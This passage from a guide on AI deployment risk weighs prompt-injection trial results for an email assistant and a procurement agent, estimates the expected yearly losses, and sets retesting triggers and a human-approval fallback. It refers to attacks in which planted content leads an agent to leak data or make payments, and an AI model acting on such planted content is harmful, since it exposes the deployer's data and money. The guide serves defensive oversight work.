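The email assistant's file shows why it helps to read the entries together. The trial results are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 5%, and the planted-draft results are consistent with staff missing up to 20% of leaks. If every successful attack produces a draft that leaks data, and the costs are still £50,000 for a missed draft and £2,000 for a stopped one, the expected yearly loss could be as high as about £13,900 (24 × 0.05 × £11,600). The head of the department is being asked to accept that figure, rather than the company's first estimate of £2,400. If it is too high, better staff training may reduce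 it more cheaply than a better model would.

The procurement agent needs the most evidence because it can lose money directly. Its 360 clean trials are enough evidence for the £5,000 yearly loss the company was willing to accept. But large payments that staff approve fall outside the caps, so neither the trials nor the £6,000 limit covers them. The results from the planted invoices are the only evidence in the file about those payments, and the finance director should look at those results first.

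### When to test again

An expiry date sets the longest time a deployer can rely on its evidence. Some changes should end that reliance sooner, though few invalidate all of the evidence.

| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Attack success rates, false positive rates and the system card | Limits that other software enforces, after a quick rerun of the refusal tests |
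| A tool or permission | The inspection of routes, and any claim about the largest possible loss | Tests of how well staff spot harmful requests |
| A data source | Attack trials, which did not cover the new way in | Limits on what the system can do |
| A newly published attack | Attack trials that did not include it | Limits that do not depend on what the model reads |

The deployer controls its own tools and data sources, so its ordinary change procedures can catch changes to them. A model change made by the supplier is harder to notice. The deployer can ask for notice in the contract, fix the model version where the supplier allows it, log the version with every request, and run a small set of attacks each day to catch sudden changes in behaviour.

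Suppliers also revise their reports after publishing them. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in the month it came out. It said more about the limitations of its alignment tests, corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and added sections on further models and a new product. A deployer should keep a dated copy of the card it relied on and check later versions for corrections to the figures it used in its decision.

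New attacks are published too often for a deployer to retest after each one. It can limit retesting to attacks that work on the model it uses, or on a similar system with similar access. The museum can leave even those retests until its next yearly review. The procurement agent's owner might allow five working days for a retest and require a person to approve every payment until the retest is done.

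The same fallback makes the expiry date effective. If the finance director has not signed a new file by 31 March 2027, the payment system can start sending all of the agent's proposed payments to a person the next morning. The company's suppliers still get paid, and the extra work gives finance staff a reason to ask for the tests.
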